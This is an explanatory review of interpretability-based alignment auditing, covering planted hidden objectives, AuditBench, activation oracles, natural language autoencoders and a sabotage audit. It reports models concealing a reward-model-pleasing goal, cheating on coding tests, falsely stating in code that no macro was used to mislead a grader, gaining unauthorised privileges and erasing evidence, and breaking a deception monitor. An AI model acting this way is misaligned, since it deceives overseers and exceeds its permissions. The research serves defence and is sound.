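Researchers often evaluate such agents by checking whether they reproduce published findings. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent with Claude Opus 4.1 and gave it six circuits that people had already explained. The agent ran about 14 experiments or other tool calls per component, and its explanations came fairly close to the published ones. But so did those of a simpler system in which Claude received a fixed set of results and wrote its explanation in one attempt.

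Haklay and colleagues then found several reasons to distrust the comparison:

- **The published answer may be wrong or incomplete.** Researchers had described one attention head in Pythia-160M as attending to the previous token. In 150 ordinary texts, the previous token received the most attention only 42% of the time.
- **The model may remember the answer.** When asked directly, Claude could list the components of the GPT-2 circuit for sentences about people like Mary and John, along with their roles. It never mentioned during the experiments that it recognised the task.
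- **The model may guess.** For a task about objects in boxes, Claude could suggest an algorithm close to the published one without running any experiments.
- **The score ignores the method.** An agent that designs careful tests gets no more credit than one that reaches the same description by luck.

They mixed random noise into Claude's experimental results for the Mary and John task to find out how much it relied on memory. Its accuracy fell substantially once noise made up more than 70% of the results, so it was using the evidence to some extent. Smaller amounts of noise had little effect, which could mean that Claude filled the gaps from memory or could still detect the pattern.

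They also propose a check that doesn't need a published answer. If two attention heads have the same function, swapping their weights should hardly change the network's output. The check therefore measures whether the heads an agent groups together are more interchangeable with each other than with the rest. On a scale from −1 to 1, the groups from the published papers scored between 0.02 and 0.21, random groups scored between −0.28 and −0.18, and the agent's groups averaged between −0.13 and 0.07. The check can show that an agent has grouped the right heads, but not that it has described them correctly.

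Agents nevertheless answer part of the objection, because a person no longer has to write each hypothesis. They can also test many more candidates than people can, which makes held-out tests more important. It is less clear that they would propose algorithms no person would think of, since they learn from human research and Mechanist also searches that research for ideas. An agent could demonstrate this convincingly by finding something like the Fourier method for clock addition before anyone had published it. Researchers can no longer use the clock addition network for this test, because current language models have probably been trained on descriptions of it.

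## Searching for a goal that nobody has named

HyVE starts from a circuit that has already been found, and Mechanist starts from a topic. An alignment audit, a systematic investigation into whether a model has undesired objectives, may have neither. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) defines a model as having an objective if it acts consistently with pursuing it across many settings, including settings absent from its training. The paper calls the objective hidden if the model generally does not disclose it when asked.

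Searching for an unnamed goal is the hardest case for causal abstraction. Suppose a chatbot adds chocolate to a soup recipe. A researcher who suspects it does this to please whoever grades its answers can write a high-level model with a variable for the grader's taste, and predict that the chocolate will disappear when that variable changes. Without that suspicion, the researcher has no variable to locate and therefore no counterfactual label. HyperDAS would need a description of the concept, and PSI would need a list of answers. The chocolate alone doesn't reveal a goal, because the chatbot might have picked up the habit from odd recipes in its training data. A model with a hidden goal may also behave well for as long as doing so serves that goal.

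Researchers can train an SAE without suspecting a particular goal, but an auditor with a million features must still decide which ones to read. To test whether SAEs help auditors find such a goal, researchers have planted goals in models and asked people or AI agents to find them.

### A model trained to please its graders

Developers often train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a second network, the reward model, learns to imitate human ratings and then scores the chatbot's responses. Marks and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to do whatever reward models supposedly score highly, even when users would not want it.

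The researchers began by inventing 52 scoring errors, or biases, in reward models. For example, reward models supposedly give higher scores to recipes with chocolate and lower scores to responses that recommend seeing a doctor. They then had a language model write documents that treated these biases as established fact, including paper abstracts, company memos and chat logs. Many cited a fictional Oxford study. The researchers continued Claude's pretraining on these documents, so that it learned about the biases before it had any reason to exploit them.

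Next, they fine-tuned the model on responses that exploited 47 of the biases and used reinforcement learning with a simulated reward model that had the same 47. The model also began to exploit the other five more often, although its training had never rewarded this. This result and a test on newly invented biases suggest that the model had learned a general objective and not just the 47 behaviors it was trained on.

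At first the model sometimes admitted what it was doing. The researchers therefore included concealment among the 47 biases, with reward models supposedly giving extremely low scores to responses that acknowledge the influence of flawed training. They also included prompts designed to extract a confession, and rewarded the model for resisting.

### Four teams look for the secret

Four teams who knew none of this investigated the model. After an open-ended search, they had to explain why it ended poems with a verse about the poem itself, one of the five biases left out of fine-tuning. A correct report had to trace this habit to known biases of reward models and list more than 90% of them. The model would recite all 52 biases when asked about the Oxford study, so the hard part was finding out about the study. The times below run until that discovery.

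| Team | Access | Route to the answer | Hours with anyone at work | Total researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights, training data, SAEs | An SAE feature for reward-model biases | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights, training data, SAEs | Odd behaviours, prefilled replies, then an SAE feature | 11 | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and training data, no SAEs | Prefilled replies and keyword searches | 6 | 10 |
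| 4 | Conversation through an API only | Not found | At least 14 | At least 70 |

The training data included 4.5 million sequences of pretraining text. About 450 of them, or one in 10,000, contained the invented documents, which is far too few to find by reading at random.

Team 1's success was the work of one researcher, who gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors" and inspected the SAE features most active on the final full stop. After checking almost 200 features, the researcher found one whose examples in the training data were documents about reward-model biases. The organisers had planned a single team with SAEs. But this researcher was in New York and finished before most of the team in California had woken up, so the organisers made the others a separate team.

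Team 2 started by chatting with the model and listing its quirks. The team found a feature that was active when the model abruptly changed course, for instance to recommend a film, and then looked at features with similar directions. One of these led to 44 fine-tuning examples in which the organisers had accidentally left the labels of a hidden scratchpad. The team prefilled replies with such a label, writing the start of the model's answer and letting the model continue, and this produced more odd behaviours. When the team put the behaviours it had found into one prompt, the eighth most active feature was about reward-model biases.

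Team 3 also prefilled the model's replies, opening a supposed scratchpad with "I should remember not to mention". It collected hundreds of continuations, some of which mentioned reward models and an Oxford study. The team was about to search the training data for these terms, but another search succeeded first because a fictional person called Carlos Mendoza appeared in both a training example and one of the invented documents. Such a coincidence will be rare in real audits, but the planned searches would have worked without it.

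Team 4 had no training data and identified fewer than 15% of the model's odd behaviours. It sometimes came close, such as when the model rated its own sycophancy at 8.5 out of 10. Marks and colleagues think the team had too many hypotheses. For example, it could not rule out that the developers had trained each quirk directly. Seeing the training data would have made that explanation unlikely.

### How much the SAEs contributed

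The fastest team used SAEs, but so did the slowest of the three that succeeded, and the team without them needed a third as many researcher-hours as Team 2. There were only four teams, and they differed in size and background, so their times are weak evidence about which method is better.

Marks and colleagues, whose company helped develop SAEs, also weakened the case for them with a later experiment. They used Team 1's sentence as a query for semantic search, in which a small separate network looks for text with a similar meaning. One of the invented documents came up as the 20th result. This search doesn't use the audited model, so it cannot reveal anything hidden inside that model. The SAE feature may likewise have responded to both the sentence and the documents only because both were about badly behaved AI.

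Two other uses of SAEs did better than the search. In one, the researchers used examples of the odd behaviour. When asked what wedding rings are made of, the model added the atomic number of gold. On this example, the feature for reward-model biases was the 18th most active of a million. Semantic search usually fails on such examples, since text about wedding rings does not resemble text about reward models. In the other, the researchers looked at the marker that opens the assistant's turn in a conversation. Only 83 features were active on more than 90% of these markers, and two of them concerned reward-model biases. That is few enough to read through, but the researchers already knew the answer and thought to check the marker only after noticing the feature there, so a blind auditor might have looked elsewhere.

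A larger problem is that the secret was written in the training data. The SAEs learned from text that included the invented documents, and the auditors learned what the feature meant from those same documents. Goals that arise in ordinary training may never appear in writing. In a later study, AI agents acting as auditors succeeded with an SAE trained on the invented documents and failed with one trained without them.

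Some evidence on this point is positive. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B and trained it to conceal its goal better. Attempts to make it admit the goal almost never worked. Yet a public SAE, trained on neither this model nor the documents, had a feature that was active when the model added needless decimals, recommended films or quoted population figures, behaviours that look unrelated. In the original Llama, however, the feature mostly responded to chemistry and technology, so its label would hardly have suggested reward models, and no team of auditors tried to use it.

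### Fifty-six models and an AI investigator

People can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore used an AI agent as the auditor and gave it many more models to investigate. They trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or inventing citations. For each behaviour, they trained some models on example conversations and others on documents that described the behaviour. They then trained all the models not to confess, half by a weaker method and half by a stronger one, which gives 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

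The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the model in all 13 configurations and had an extra tool in 12 of them. It made up to ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. The researchers ran every combination of model and tool 16 times.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Completing ordinary text, with generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with generated prompts | 53.2% |
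| Prefilled replies, with generated prompts | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| The same three tools without generated prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The blog post that accompanied the release in March 2026 gives a slightly higher success rate without extra tools, about 37%. In the three best configurations, another language model wrote a varied set of prompts and the agent read the results. None of these configurations requires access to the model's hidden states.

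SAEs gave little benefit on average for any type of model. Tools that use hidden states, taken together, raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on document-trained models with weaker concealment. They made almost no difference on conversation-trained models with weaker concealment, and they lowered the success rate by three to four percentage points on models with stronger concealment.

In one case, though, an SAE gave the agent a hypothesis it lacked. Some models express scepticism about regulating AI, but only when the conversation turns to specific laws. On the version trained on documents with the weaker concealment, the agent found this bias in one of 16 runs by chatting and in eight with the SAE. The researchers had recorded the strongest SAE features on 50 general prompts, including features for AI governance, regulation and criticism of governments. The agent then asked about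 AI policy and discovered the bias. Advocates of SAEs hope for this sort of discovery, but two of the prompting tools led the agent to the same answer in 15 of 16 runs.

Every tool that reads hidden states failed on another behaviour, in which the models praise the work of Anthropic researchers and treat everyone else normally. When the agent had the model write messages from imaginary users, many of the users said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated staff of different companies and found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs.

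### Why good evidence did not help the agent

A tool could produce clear evidence without making the agent more successful. The simplest reason was that the agent didn't use it. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never tried it. When the agent could prefill the model's replies, it often supplied words the model would probably have written anyway.

Other tools misled the agent. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agent spent its time investigating those faults. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model only about a third as often as agents without them. Half of the agents that read the summaries tested ideas taken from Petri, such as self-preservation, that were unrelated to the planted behaviours.

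The agent also had trouble turning evidence into a hypothesis. Some models cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that returns the expected test results. The SAE showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming, which were close to the answer, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code. An SAE can reveal the relevant subject without showing how the model behaves when that subject comes up.

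A more capable agent would probably waste less evidence, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap to narrow. Their benchmark is also generous, because all 56 models had something to find and the agent had ten guesses. The success rates therefore do not measure how often a tool would lead an auditor to flag a model that has nothing to find.

One way to shorten the list of features is to remove those that other models share. Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, train one dictionary on four known models and use its features to rebuild the hidden states of a fifth. They then train a second SAE only on what is left over. They planted three objectives, including promoting a fictional dessert brand and advocating the Flying Spaghetti Monster, in each of two models. In all six cases, the top-ranked leftover feature matched the planted objective.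 On Mistral only, they also tried an ordinary SAE and a method that compares two models, and neither achieved this result. But these objectives are narrow and outlandish. A goal that all the known models had learned, such as pleasing their reward models, would probably be in the shared dictionary and would not stand out.

### Putting questions to a hidden state

An SAE feature needs a label, and a poor label can hide a useful feature. Two newer tools describe hidden states directly in words. The first is the activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's hidden states. In the version by Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, the prompt contains a question and some placeholder tokens. If h is the oracle's own hidden state at a placeholder and v the hidden state under investigation, the oracle continues from

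h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖.

The formula rescales v to the length of h and adds the result to h. The oracle learns from about a million examples with known answers, such as whether a film review is positive, what hidden instructions a chatbot received, or which words came just before or after.

The researchers tested it on models with secrets that none of these examples covered. One set of models gives hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used hidden states. On another task, where a model follows coded instructions, the difference was smaller, at 59% and 52%. On three of four auditing tasks, the oracles matched or beat every other method, including those that only prompt the model. In the AI-regulation case from AuditBench, an oracle led the agent to the right answer in 14 of 16 runs, more often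 than the SAE did.

Activation oracles require less from the researcher than DAS, since asking a question doesn't require a high-level model. But the question can contain a hypothesis. A researcher who asks for the secret word must already suspect that there is one, and Karvonen and colleagues wrote two questions for each secret and kept the one that worked better in validation. AuditBench avoided this by asking the oracle general questions at every token, though the oracle's answers were sometimes too vague to act on.

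### Hidden states described without a question

The second tool needs no question at all. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced a method, developed at Anthropic, that replaces the SAE's list of features with a short English text. One copy of the audited model, the verbaliser, receives a hidden state h and writes a description z. A second copy, the reconstructor, sees only z and tries to rebuild the hidden state. Training reduces the average of

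‖h − AR(z)‖²,

where AR(z) is the reconstructor's output. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning and earns more reward the closer the reconstruction is to h.

This loss does not require z to be readable, so the researchers first trained both copies on summaries written by Claude, then penalised the verbaliser for drifting from the style of those summaries. The finished natural language autoencoders (NLAs) recovered 60–80% of the variance in the hidden states.

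Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reran the 2025 auditing game with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor, this time training both an NLA and an SAE on general text without the invented documents. With the NLA but no access to the training data, the auditor found the hidden motivation in 12–15% of runs. Without the NLA, it succeeded in less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the auditor got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, read the NLA's descriptions at points along the response, and found one that called this a known reward-model bias. The SAE had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea that connects the quirks.

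Team 4 had failed under similar conditions, so this is progress, although about six runs in seven still failed. The result also depended on a favourable choice of layer. The researchers trained the NLA just before the model's midpoint, where earlier work had located the feature for reward-model biases. Explanations from NLAs trained at a layer two thirds of the way through the model mentioned individual biases but never reward models. The auditor had no access to the invented documents, but the model had learned its goal from them, and they stated that goal in words. A goal that no text stated might be harder to describe.

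When the auditor could search the pretraining text, a search for a keyword such as "reward model" turned up the documents almost at once, and the NLA added nothing. Agents did worse when they also had the fine-tuning data, because they expected to find the cause there and mostly searched that data.

### Whether a readable description is true

NLA descriptions often contain false details. One included a white jacket that the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about a text's general theme are more reliable than specific ones, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs over several tokens. They could check this only for claims about the text, because there is no comparable record of what the model is thinking.

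*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, October 2026) argued that the training objective cannot close this gap. Suppose a description lists words that occur with a hidden state, such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and adds a claim that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The list may be enough to rebuild the state. If so, replacing the claim with one that the model is guessing the reader's social class would change the score only as far as the new wording shifts the reconstruction. A good reconstruction shows that the text identifies the state, but not that it correctly explains what the state does.

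An experiment from the same month fits this argument. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the true description of a hidden state beat descriptions of other states in all 320 comparisons. But it won only 56–64% of the time (guessing would win 50%) against fluent versions of itself with one, two or four claims falsified.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have some evidence on the other side. Deleting a true claim from a description hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, although the effect was weak and again concerned only claims about the text. They also edited descriptions and used the reconstructor to turn the edits into interventions. Changing "rabbit" to "mouse" in a description of a half-finished couplet changed the rhyme about half the time. Šekrst and Geld accept that this connects the state to the output, but they argue that the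 evidence comes from the intervention, not the reconstruction score.

They add that such checks are missing where auditors most need them, because nobody can observe a production model's hidden goal. This slightly overstates the problem. Under the definition that Marks and colleagues use, an objective affects behaviour in new settings, so auditors can test a description that names one. The criticism is harder to answer for beliefs that don't affect the model's behaviour.

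Later versions reduce the errors but do not eliminate them. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) train the verbaliser against the whole range of hidden states that a description would fit, which limits the growth of false claims during training. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) add a short final stage in which another model rewards true statements about the text and penalises false ones.

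Bazzani and Mossing also tested what an auditor can learn from the descriptions. Qwen3-8B was better at inferring a writer's native language from descriptions of its own hidden states than from the essay itself, so the NLA drew out knowledge the model does not readily report. But neither longer training nor a better design made the descriptions more useful for telling whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. The researchers also cite a separate finding that NLAs and similar tools gave no advantage over reading the transcript for another causal question, predicting how a changed prompt would affect a model.

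### Interpretability in audits of released models

Anthropic has used NLAs to audit its models before release. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The NLA descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply began, and in one case before the only obvious cue in the prompt, the word "vodka". The auditors suspected that some training examples paired translated questions with untranslated answers, searched for such examples and found them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues doubt that anyone would have thought to ask an activation oracle the right question.

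In another case, the auditors rigged a calculator to return 492 when the answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer beforehand and relied on its own result. A second method, which traces how SAE features contribute to an output, supported this account.

The audit of Claude Mythos Preview found more worrying behaviour. The model was told not to use macros in a task, but it used one and added a line to its code stating that it had not. The NLA descriptions presented this line as a way to mislead a grader, which the model's written output never mentioned. Bazzani and Mossing describe a second incident, in which an early version found a way to gain unauthorised privileges and then removed the evidence. The NLA described the removal as an attempt to avoid detection. Bazzani and Mossing also report that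 NLA descriptions from the training of Claude Opus 4.8 pointed to reasoning about a grader, even though neither the prompt nor the response mentioned grading.

Most of these investigations began with a strange transcript, and the NLA suggested why the model had behaved that way. Explaining known behaviour is useful, but it is easier than finding a goal in a model that has done nothing suspicious. Auditors also have to choose where to look, because an NLA writes about 500 tokens for every hidden state it describes, which makes it impractical to cover a transcript of more than about ten thousand tokens. Averaging neighbouring hidden states saves work, but Bazzani and Mossing found that it helps only when the information is spread over many tokens, as in a long fabricated passage, and that it made a secret word harder to find.

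Auditors also use NLAs to check an existing suspicion that a model can tell when it is being tested. Anthropic's announcement reports signs of this on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of ordinary conversations. The rate fell when the researchers made test prompts more realistic. Šekrst and Geld object that a hidden state would change in the same way if it merely registered artificial-looking prompts. The measurements therefore show that the model distinguishes tests from ordinary use, but they do not show that it believes it is being tested.

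### An audit that begins with a suspicion

An auditor who knows what to look for has an easier task. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (January 2026), Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues tested whether Anthropic's usual audit would detect a model that was sabotaging the company. They prepared five versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5, three of which had learned from examples to sabotage Anthropic's work, for instance by deleting data or breaking code. None had been trained to conceal its behavior.

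Anthropic's internal version of Petri produced about 2,100 test conversations for each model. Samuel Bowman, who has a similar role in the company's real audits, then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs. He classified all five correctly. He was more than 97% confident about each of the three saboteurs and less than 50% confident that either of the other two was one. In one transcript, a model was asked to repair a crashed program that monitors AI systems for deception, and it stopped the crashes by making the detection functions return empty lists.

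On its own, the automated agent identified only one of the three saboteurs. It nearly always flagged the sabotage in its summaries of individual conversations, but the evidence disappeared when it combined thousands of these summaries into a report and a set of average scores. The two harmless models also misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models do, so the averages for the subtler saboteurs did not stand out. Bowman found the proof by reading the highest-scoring transcripts himself.

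This audit did not need SAEs or any other access to hidden states. Because the auditors already suspected sabotage, they could write test scenarios about Anthropic's own systems and score every conversation for it. Even so, one of the most useful scores was for bizarre behaviour in general, which led Bowman to many of the incriminating transcripts. A real audit might also be harder, because every saboteur in this test did something blatant at least occasionally. If a model only made errors that looked like honest mistakes, auditors might have to compare its average performance across many tasks, which Treutlein and colleagues have not seen their automated agents do effectively.

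## Testing a suspected mechanism or goal

Bowman could look for sabotage because he already suspected it. Researchers who suspect something, for whatever reason, need a way to test it. On one view of the dispute, discovery and testing are stages of the same inquiry, so SAEs and causal abstraction don't have to compete. For example, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) used features to form hypotheses about Claude 3.5 Haiku, then intervened on the model to check them.

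A similar proposal comes from the causal abstraction side. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), including Potts, suggest that an automated method could describe a feature in words. Researchers could then turn the description into a small high-level model, in which the input determines a concept and the concept determines the output, and test that model with interchange interventions.

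### Editing a feature

A feature that is active whenever a model recommends chocolate may have nothing to do with why it recommends chocolate. To find out, researchers change the feature's activation and let the model continue its run. If v is the feature's direction, f its activation on the current input and f* the new activation, the edited hidden state is

x + (f* − f)v.

Suppose x = (3.5, 4), and the only active feature has the direction (0.6, 0.8) and an activation of 5. The SAE rebuilds x as (3, 4), which leaves an error of (0.5, 0). Lowering the activation to 2 gives (3.5, 4) − 3(0.6, 0.8) = (1.7, 1.6). This edit keeps the error, because dropping it might change the output for reasons unrelated to the feature.

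In their study of hidden objectives, Marks and colleagues used such edits to search for the features behind odd behaviour. They multiplied a feature's activation by 1 + α in one run and by 1 − α in another, then measured the difference in the log-probability of the odd text. They tried this on six examples, including an omelette recipe with chocolate. With α = 4, a feature for reward-model biases was among the 63 most influential of a million features in all six examples, and in five it ranked higher by influence than by activation.

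However, strengthening a feature for the biases often made the biased text less likely, which is the wrong direction. The researchers could not explain this and ranked features by the size of the effect, ignoring its sign. They also chose α = 4 after seeing that it worked. At that strength, one of the two runs sets the feature to −3 times its normal activation, a value that an SAE with a ReLU never produces.

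Potts considers it unproductive to sort methods into causal and non-causal ones, because researchers can use nearly all of them for either purpose. For example, a probe finds a correlation, but its weights also define a direction for editing a hidden state. An SAE describes hidden states, and researchers can intervene on the network by putting an edited reconstruction back into it. Potts cares instead about which conclusions a method supports in a particular use.

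Researchers on either side of the dispute could have run one experiment by Lindsey and colleagues. When Claude correctly names Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas are active along the way. The researchers suppressed those features and activated the California features they had found on a prompt about Oakland, and Claude answered "Sacramento". In the terms of causal abstraction, the Dallas prompt is the base, the Oakland prompt is the source, the state is the intermediate variable and Sacramento is the counterfactual label. DAS uses counterfactual labels to find where to edit, but here the researchers used the features to find it.

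### Circuits made of features

This combination of methods goes back to Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. They complained that earlier methods for studying fine-grained parts of a network, including Geiger's, "demand that researchers begin with the answer". They instead treat every SAE feature and every reconstruction error as a node in the network's computation, then look for the nodes that matter to a given behaviour.

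Take the inputs "The teacher" and "The teachers", which call for "is" and "are". The researchers want to know how far the model's preference for "are" would move if one feature took its value from the other input. Running this test for every feature would take too long, so they estimate the effect from the gradient, which measures how the preference responds to a small change in the feature:

effect ≈ gradient × (value on the other input − value on this input).

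If the feature's activation is 4 on this input and 1 on the other, and the gradient is −0.5, the estimated effect is 1.5. The nodes with the largest effects form the circuit. In Pythia-70M, fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance at matching verbs to subjects, whereas about 1,500 neurons accounted for only half. This comparison overstates the features' advantage, because some of the nodes are reconstruction errors, and each error is a whole vector. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) has since argued that circuits of neurons can be sparse as well.

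In another experiment, the researchers trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses, using data in which gender predicted profession perfectly. A person then read the features in the classifier's circuit and removed those that seemed irrelevant to profession. On balanced data, accuracy on profession rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, while the share of predictions that matched gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0%, close to chance. After some retraining, accuracy on profession reached 93.1%. Nobody had to name gender as the problem beforehand, but the researchers had introduced the problem deliberately, and anyone reading the features would recognise gender.

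Anthropic's later attribution graphs follow the same plan on a larger scale, with 30 million transcoder features for Claude 3.5 Haiku. A graph describes a replacement model that only approximates Claude, so Lindsey and colleagues use it as a source of hypotheses, which they test on Claude itself. They labeled and grouped the features before measuring the effect of any edit, so they could not adjust the labels or groups to fit the results. The graphs gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from that quarter.

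### How Claude plans a rhyme

The couplet about the carrot and the rabbit is one of those cases. According to Anthropic's summary of the work, the researchers had guessed that Claude wrote word by word without much forethought. If so, features for the rhyme and features for the topic would combine to produce "rabbit" when Claude reached the end of the line.

Instead, the important features were already active on the line break. Those for words rhyming with "it" activated features for two candidates, "rabbit" and "habit", and the first of these later promoted the word "rabbit" at the end of the line. This suggested a high-level model with a variable for the planned word, which should affect both the ending and the words that lead up to it. Lindsey and colleagues tested it in several ways:

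- They suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and activated "green", a feature from another poem, at one token after another. The edit changed the final word only when they made it at the line break.
- They suppressed "rabbit" alone, and Claude changed the middle of the line to suit "habit".
- They activated "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 other poems. Claude ended the line with the chosen word in 70% of cases.

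The third test shows how strongly these features can control a line, but it is weaker evidence about what Claude normally does. In one poem, the first line ended in "light", and without the edit Claude ended the second line with "night". With the "green" feature active, Claude ended it with "green", which doesn't rhyme. The edit put the model in a state it would probably not have reached by itself. The second test is more informative because it removed a feature that was already active, and the words before the ending changed as the planning hypothesis predicts.

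The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the others, Claude may improvise, or the transcoder may lack features for the planned words. Still, the features led the researchers to a hypothesis they had not favoured, and the interventions could have refuted it.

### Rhymes in other models

Later work on open models shows why the interventions were necessary. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) trained linear probes to predict the rhyming word from hidden states in the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families. In the largest model of each family, the hidden state at the line break held clear information about the coming rhyme. Ma and Rui then replaced that state with one from a couplet with a different rhyme.

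In Gemma 3 27B, up to 63% of the second lines switched to the new rhyme. In Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B, the swap had almost no effect at any layer, although swapping the last word of the first line worked well. These two models have information about the rhyme at the line break but apparently don't use it there. Probing alone would have led to the same conclusion about all three models. The 63% figure is imprecise (95% confidence interval 48–78%) because it comes from five pairs of prompts. But Ma and Rui also found that five attention heads carried about 90% of the effect from the rhyme word to the line break.

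A switch to a new rhyme does not show that the model planned a particular word. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set a stricter standard. A model plans a word only if an internal representation of that word causes the model both to produce it later and to prepare for it. For example, a model that completes "Someone who handles financial records is" with "accountant" must first choose "an" over "a".

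In the Qwen3 family, Hanna and Ameisen found transcoder features for "accountant" at the point where the model produces the article. Removing such features made models worse at producing "an". Multiplying them by five corrected many of the failures, while multiplying random features did not help. The features had almost no effect where the right article was "a", which models tend to produce anyway.

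When writing couplets, even the larger Qwen3 models often settled on a rhyme early but rarely shaped the rest of the line around it. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports that steering can change the rhyme in many models, and notes that rhyming requires only limited planning. The result for Claude therefore seems sound for the poems where the features appeared, but researchers can't assume that other models write couplets the same way. Ameisen, who works at Anthropic, contributed to both this paper and the original study, so the partly negative result did not come from a rival group.

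### Separate habits or a single aim

Goals are harder to test than rhymes, because very different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. The model in the auditing game might have picked up 47 separate habits, one for each bias that its training rewarded, or it might have acquired a single aim of doing whatever it believes reward models rate highly. Both explanations fit everything it did in training.

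To test whether the model had learned separate habits or a goal of pleasing reward models, Marks and colleagues told it about new biases. Each prompt contained several news articles, one of which reported a newly discovered preference of reward models, such as one for code blocks or the word "riveting". The prompt then asked about one of the other articles. A model that aims to please reward models has a reason to add a code block to an answer about solar panels, which a model with only 47 habits lacks.

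The model might also copy any preference it reads about, regardless of who holds it. The researchers therefore wrote versions of the articles that attributed the preference to mathematicians, physicists, academic reviewers or people learning English. The score is the rate at which the model follows preferences attributed to reward models minus its average rate for these four groups. For example, if a model added code blocks to 30% of its answers when the preference was attributed to reward models and to an average of 10% for the other groups, its score would be 0.20.

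The score was close to zero for the original Claude 3.5 Haiku and stayed there after the model was trained on the documents about reward models. It rose as the researchers trained the model to exploit the biases, which supports the single-aim explanation. But a control model that had the same later training without the documents also began to favour reward models, though less on average. The researchers could not explain why.

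The five biases left out of this training give clearer evidence. The share of relevant responses in which the main model exploited them rose from 20% to 45%. For a model trained without the documents, it rose only from 17% to 20%. The fine-tuning data included a few examples of these biases by mistake, but a version trained without that data also began to exploit them more.

Lindsey and colleagues looked for the aim inside the same model. They found a transcoder feature for the biases. It was active in all 100 short conversations they tried, but in only one of the same 100 questions without the conversation format. The table shows the effects of suppressing this feature and several related ones.

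| Behaviour | Did training reward it? | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a verse about the poem itself | No | about 48% | about 12% |
| Telling someone who asked about law schools to call 911 | No | 42% | 6% |
| Telling the same person to vote | Yes | 56% | 0% |

The chocolate example was different because the features that contributed most had no connection with reward models. When asked for the best ingredient in a soup, the model answered "chocolate" mainly because of features for herbs and other cooking topics. The features for the biases contributed only weakly, although suppressing them was enough to change the answer to "vegetables". The model had apparently learned both a general aim and a separate habit of recommending chocolate. Since the suppressed features are active in nearly every conversation, it would help to know whether suppressing other equally common features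 has a similar effect.

### A hypothetical interchange intervention on a goal

The following hypothetical experiment applies causal abstraction to the question of habits and aims, using the request for a soup ingredient as an example.

Let T be true if the request is about food, R be true if reward models like chocolate in recipes, and C be true if the answer is "chocolate". The two high-level models are:

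- Habit: C = T.
- Aim: C = T and R.

The training documents said that reward models like chocolate, so R is normally true and the two models predict the same answers. Their predictions differ only when something changes R.

The base prompt contains an article about solar panels, followed by a request for the best soup ingredient in one word. The source prompt ends with the same request, but its article reports that developers have corrected their reward models, which now penalise chocolate. The researchers take the part of the hidden state that they believe contains R and copy it from the source to the base. As a control, they use a second source prompt with an article about physicists who no longer like chocolate.

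| Source article | Aim | Habit |
|---|---|---|
| Reward models now penalise chocolate | Another ingredient | Chocolate |
| Physicists now dislike chocolate | Chocolate | Chocolate |

In the first row, the swap makes R false, so a model with the aim should name something other than chocolate. A model with the habit should still say "chocolate", because both requests are about food. If the answer also changed in the second row, the researchers would probably have found a variable for somebody's dislike of chocolate rather than for the preferences of reward models.

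They would first have to check that the model stops recommending chocolate when it runs normally on the source prompt. If it doesn't, the aim does not control this behaviour and there is nothing to locate. Given the strong habit that Lindsey and colleagues found, it might be better to start with verses about the poem itself.

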